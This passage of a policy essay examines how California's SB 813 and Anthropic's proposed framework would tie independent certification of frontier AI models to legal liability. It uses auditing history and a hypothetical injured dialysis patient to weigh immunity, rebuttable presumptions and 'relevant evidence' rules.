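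Waiting also leaves developers to judge themselves. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that its safety policy was insufficient because it relied on decisions by a single private company. Less than two years later, the company dropped its commitment to pause.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the time for binding rules had come. He thinks it was right to hold back in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Detailed laws at that point might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the most serious dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency laws that would produce evidence for better rules later. He believes the evidence has now arrived, above all in the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview.

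Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computation threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorizes and inspects. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release, subject to protections against political favoritism.

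Evidence that a danger is real makes testing more urgent without making the tests more accurate. An official with the power to block a release would still need to know how much risk is unacceptable. Aviation regulators relied on accident records to set precise limits, and AI lacks such records. Still, the United States began certifying aircraft in 1927, decades before regulators adopted the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. But they learned much of what they needed from crashes, and that would be a terrible approach for a technology that might kill thousands of people at once.

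Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the legislative framework it released with Amodei's essay that no mature group of independent evaluators exists. The framework would still require developers to start using an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. Government agencies could rate evaluators on the rigor of their published reasoning and assign highly rated ones at random, to discourage developers from shopping for a lenient one. Developers could pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depended on one client. These measures resemble the reforms that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

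Supporters also expect demand to produce more certifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told Axios' *Bill spotlight* in 2025 that certifying bodies would emerge whatever legislatures did, but would work much better if lawmakers set specific targets. Fathom had an interest in the outcome. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), it counted itself among the only handful of organizations it thought could qualify as certifiers under the original bill. Demand will probably attract more certifiers, but they will compete on rigor only if someone rewards it.

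### Accountants audited before they had settled standards

Financial auditing developed in roughly the order that supporters of early certification recommend. In 1844 Britain required many companies to appoint auditors, almost a decade before accountants in Edinburgh formed the first modern professional body. The early results were poor. Many auditors were shareholders with no training, and Parliament dropped the general requirement in 1856 and did not restore it until 1900.

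The US Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sold new securities to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. The accountants' national institute did not approve a general set of auditing standards until 1948. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which Fathom has cited as a model for IVOs, was founded in 1973. It writes accounting rules for companies but does not certify them, whereas an IVO in California would propose its own methods and then apply them.

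A fraud led to one of the most important early improvements in auditing. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by the drug company McKesson & Robbins did not exist. Its auditors had followed common practice, which did not require them to inspect goods in warehouses or ask customers to confirm their debts. Within a year the institute told auditors to do both.

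Auditors therefore began practicing before their standards were settled, and using the methods exposed a serious gap. But an investigator could prove that the McKesson audit was wrong by looking in the warehouses. If a certifier underestimated the risk of a catastrophe, many years could pass before anyone noticed, as with an insurer that set its price too low. Learning by doing should work much better for misuse filter failures and agent escapes, which are common enough to count.

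American law also gave audited companies little protection. A company whose accounts misled investors was liable even if an accountant had approved the accounts, and the accountant could be liable too. Directors, however, could defend themselves by showing that they had reasonably relied on the accountant. Congress made audits compulsory but did not let companies use them as a defense, which is almost the opposite of what California first proposed for AI.

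### One injured patient under three versions of SB 813

Suppose a teenager uses the invented developer's model to write ransomware that shuts down a dialysis clinic for three days. A patient misses treatment, suffers permanent heart damage and sues the developer for $3 million.

The developer obtained a certificate for the model in March, and the attack took place in June. The teenager got past the filter with a jailbreak that had been online for nine days. An engineer had reported it on the second day, but a manager postponed the fix until after a product launch. For simplicity, assume the court accepts that the developer owed the patient reasonable care and that the model helped cause the injury, although both would probably be hard to prove.

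The original SB 813, from March 2025, gave developers an affirmative defense if a state-designated private body had certified the model and the certificate was in force at the time of the injury. An affirmative defense, if the defendant proves it, defeats a claim even when everything the injured person alleges is true. The Senate Judiciary Committee called the provision civil immunity. The only exception was for intentional misconduct, and the manager's delay looks careless rather than intentional, so the patient would probably get nothing once the developer showed its certificate.

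The defense also covered companies that used a certified model. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway. A car kills a pedestrian, and the family cannot recover damages from either the company or the developer. The committee warned that businesses would have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about one might help prove intent.

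*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Dean Ball, who worked with Fathom, was one source of the idea. It proposed protecting certified developers from claims over their customers' misuse of models, a narrower protection than the bill's. Supporters saw the idea as an exchange in which developers would take more care before an injury and face less liability afterward. If certification cut injuries from 100 to 70 a year, 30 people would be spared, but the other 70 would lose most of their chance of compensation. That could be a reasonable exchange if certification prevented the 30 injuries, but nobody had shown that it would.

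Under the May 2025 version of California's SB 813, a court would have presumed that a certified developer had used reasonable care. The presumption would have been rebuttable, meaning that an injured person could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found "contrary to the presumption" (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025).

The patient's lawyer would produce the engineer's warning, and the case could continue. Without evidence like that, the patient would probably lose, but might have lost without a certificate too, because a person suing for negligence normally has to prove carelessness. The presumption may therefore have been much weaker than it sounds. But the bill did not specify how strong the evidence had to be to set the presumption aside, and a judge who demanded strong evidence would have made it more valuable to developers.

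**Relevant evidence, September 2026.** By January 2026, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' summary of SB 813 listed no protection from lawsuits. An amendment at the July hearing gave audits a modest role in court. As signed, the bill makes an audit performed under a standard identified through the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Evidence is relevant if it makes a disputed fact more or less likely. The court would consider the audit alongside the engineer's warning and decide how much each mattered.

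This probably changes little. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the 2025 bill, told the Judiciary Committee that courts could already consider whether a defendant had followed industry standards. The wording is also odd, because it makes it relevant that a company was audited without mentioning the result. If the auditor had warned in March that repairs were too slow, the patient could use the audit against the developer. The alliance adds that the law does not explain who identifies a standard or how a court should decide whether it fits the case.

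### Matching protection to evidence

One way to decide what a certificate should buy is to increase legal protection only as evidence accumulates that the criteria work. A legislature could use an invented scale like this:

| What researchers have shown about the criteria | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| Certifiers often disagree | None |
| Certifiers agree, but nobody knows whether passing goes with lower risk | A court may hear about the audit and its limits |
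| Developers that pass cause less of a particular harm | A rebuttable presumption for that harm only |
| Hardly any careless developer can pass | An affirmative defense for that harm |

The original SB 813 would have given certificates the strongest effect on this scale when nobody had measured even how often certifiers agree.

A certificate's value as evidence depends heavily on how many careless developers pass. Suppose that half of the developers that people sue were careful, and that careful developers pass certification 90 percent of the time. If careless developers pass 30 percent of the time, the share of certified defendants who were careful is:

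(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75 percent

Suppose half of developers are careful, and that 90 percent of careful developers and 30 percent of careless ones pass certification. Three quarters of certified developers would then be careful. A court should give such a certificate some weight, but treating it as an affirmative defense would also excuse the quarter who are careless. If 80 percent of careless developers passed instead, only 53 percent of certified developers would be careful, and the certificate would be almost no evidence of care. No one knows the real pass rate for careless AI developers.

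The scale works best for common harms. After enough driving, researchers can compare crashes involving certified and uncertified self-driving cars. Catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons, so a developer might never earn protection from the largest claims. *Liability for misuse of models*, a discussion of Ball's proposal, describes a variant that happens to fit this pattern. Certified developers would get full protection for smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage, and only a rebuttable presumption for larger ones. They would lose the full protection if they behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

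Legal protection can also weaken the criteria that justified it. In a pilot with no reward, careful developers may pass more often than careless ones because neither group has prepared for the test. If passing then became worth millions of dollars, careless developers would study the test, and more of them would pass. A legislature would therefore have to check after each increase in protection whether the criteria still distinguish careful developers from careless ones, and be willing to withdraw the protection if they don't.

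Criteria can lose their value for technical reasons too. The original defense depended on whether the developer had a certificate at the time of the injury, even if advances in models had since made the test outdated. If the certificate had lapsed once a published jailbreak kept working for more than five days, it would have stopped protecting the developer four days before the attack on the clinic.

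The signed law partly avoids these problems by letting the court decide how much weight an audit deserves. As criteria improve, experts can explain why an audit deserves more weight, without the legislature having to amend the law. But judges and jurors may be impressed by a state-designated auditor and never ask how many careless companies it passes.

It is also easier to specify legal effects than to develop reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposed framework because it specifies in far more detail how federal law would override state law than how anyone would measure risk, set thresholds or create the institutions to assess models. Anthropic's framework is more cautious about legal protection. It would make evaluation compulsory, but complying with the federal rules would not in itself give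 a developer immunity or a presumption against liability under state law.

### Would anyone volunteer for so little?

A weak legal benefit may attract few developers. TechNet complained that the January 2026 version of SB 813 "lacks clear incentives". Suppose a developer expects to pay $20 million a year in injury claims, and an audit costs $1 million. Near-total immunity would easily be worth the price. If the audit reduced the expected claims by only 2 percent, it would save the developer $400,000, which is less than the audit costs.

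Anton Leicht argued in The Dispatch in 2025 that developers will accept certification in exchange for a liability shield only if ordinary liability seems too risky even when they have been careful. He said this gives supporters of the shield a reason to leave liability law unpredictable. He also doubted that money would restrain developers who believe their next model will transform the world, and argued that government needs the ability to intervene before release.

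The alliance fears the opposite, that even the modest clause in the signed law will push companies into defensive audits. Nobody can tell yet which effect will be stronger, because California has until 2028 to set up its process for designating IVOs.

Lawmakers have other ways to reward certification without reducing injured people's rights. The Judiciary Committee suggested that trust from customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward. A state could give certified models some preference when it buys software, although it would need to avoid favoring developers that had found a lenient certifier.

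Illinois made compliance audits compulsory, so it didn't need to offer developers a reward for them. A mandate forces unwilling developers to pay for checks that may prove useless, which is a good reason to start with a few. But if the $1 million audit in this example proves worthless, the developer loses that money, whereas the patient would lose a $3 million claim if the audit had given the developer immunity.
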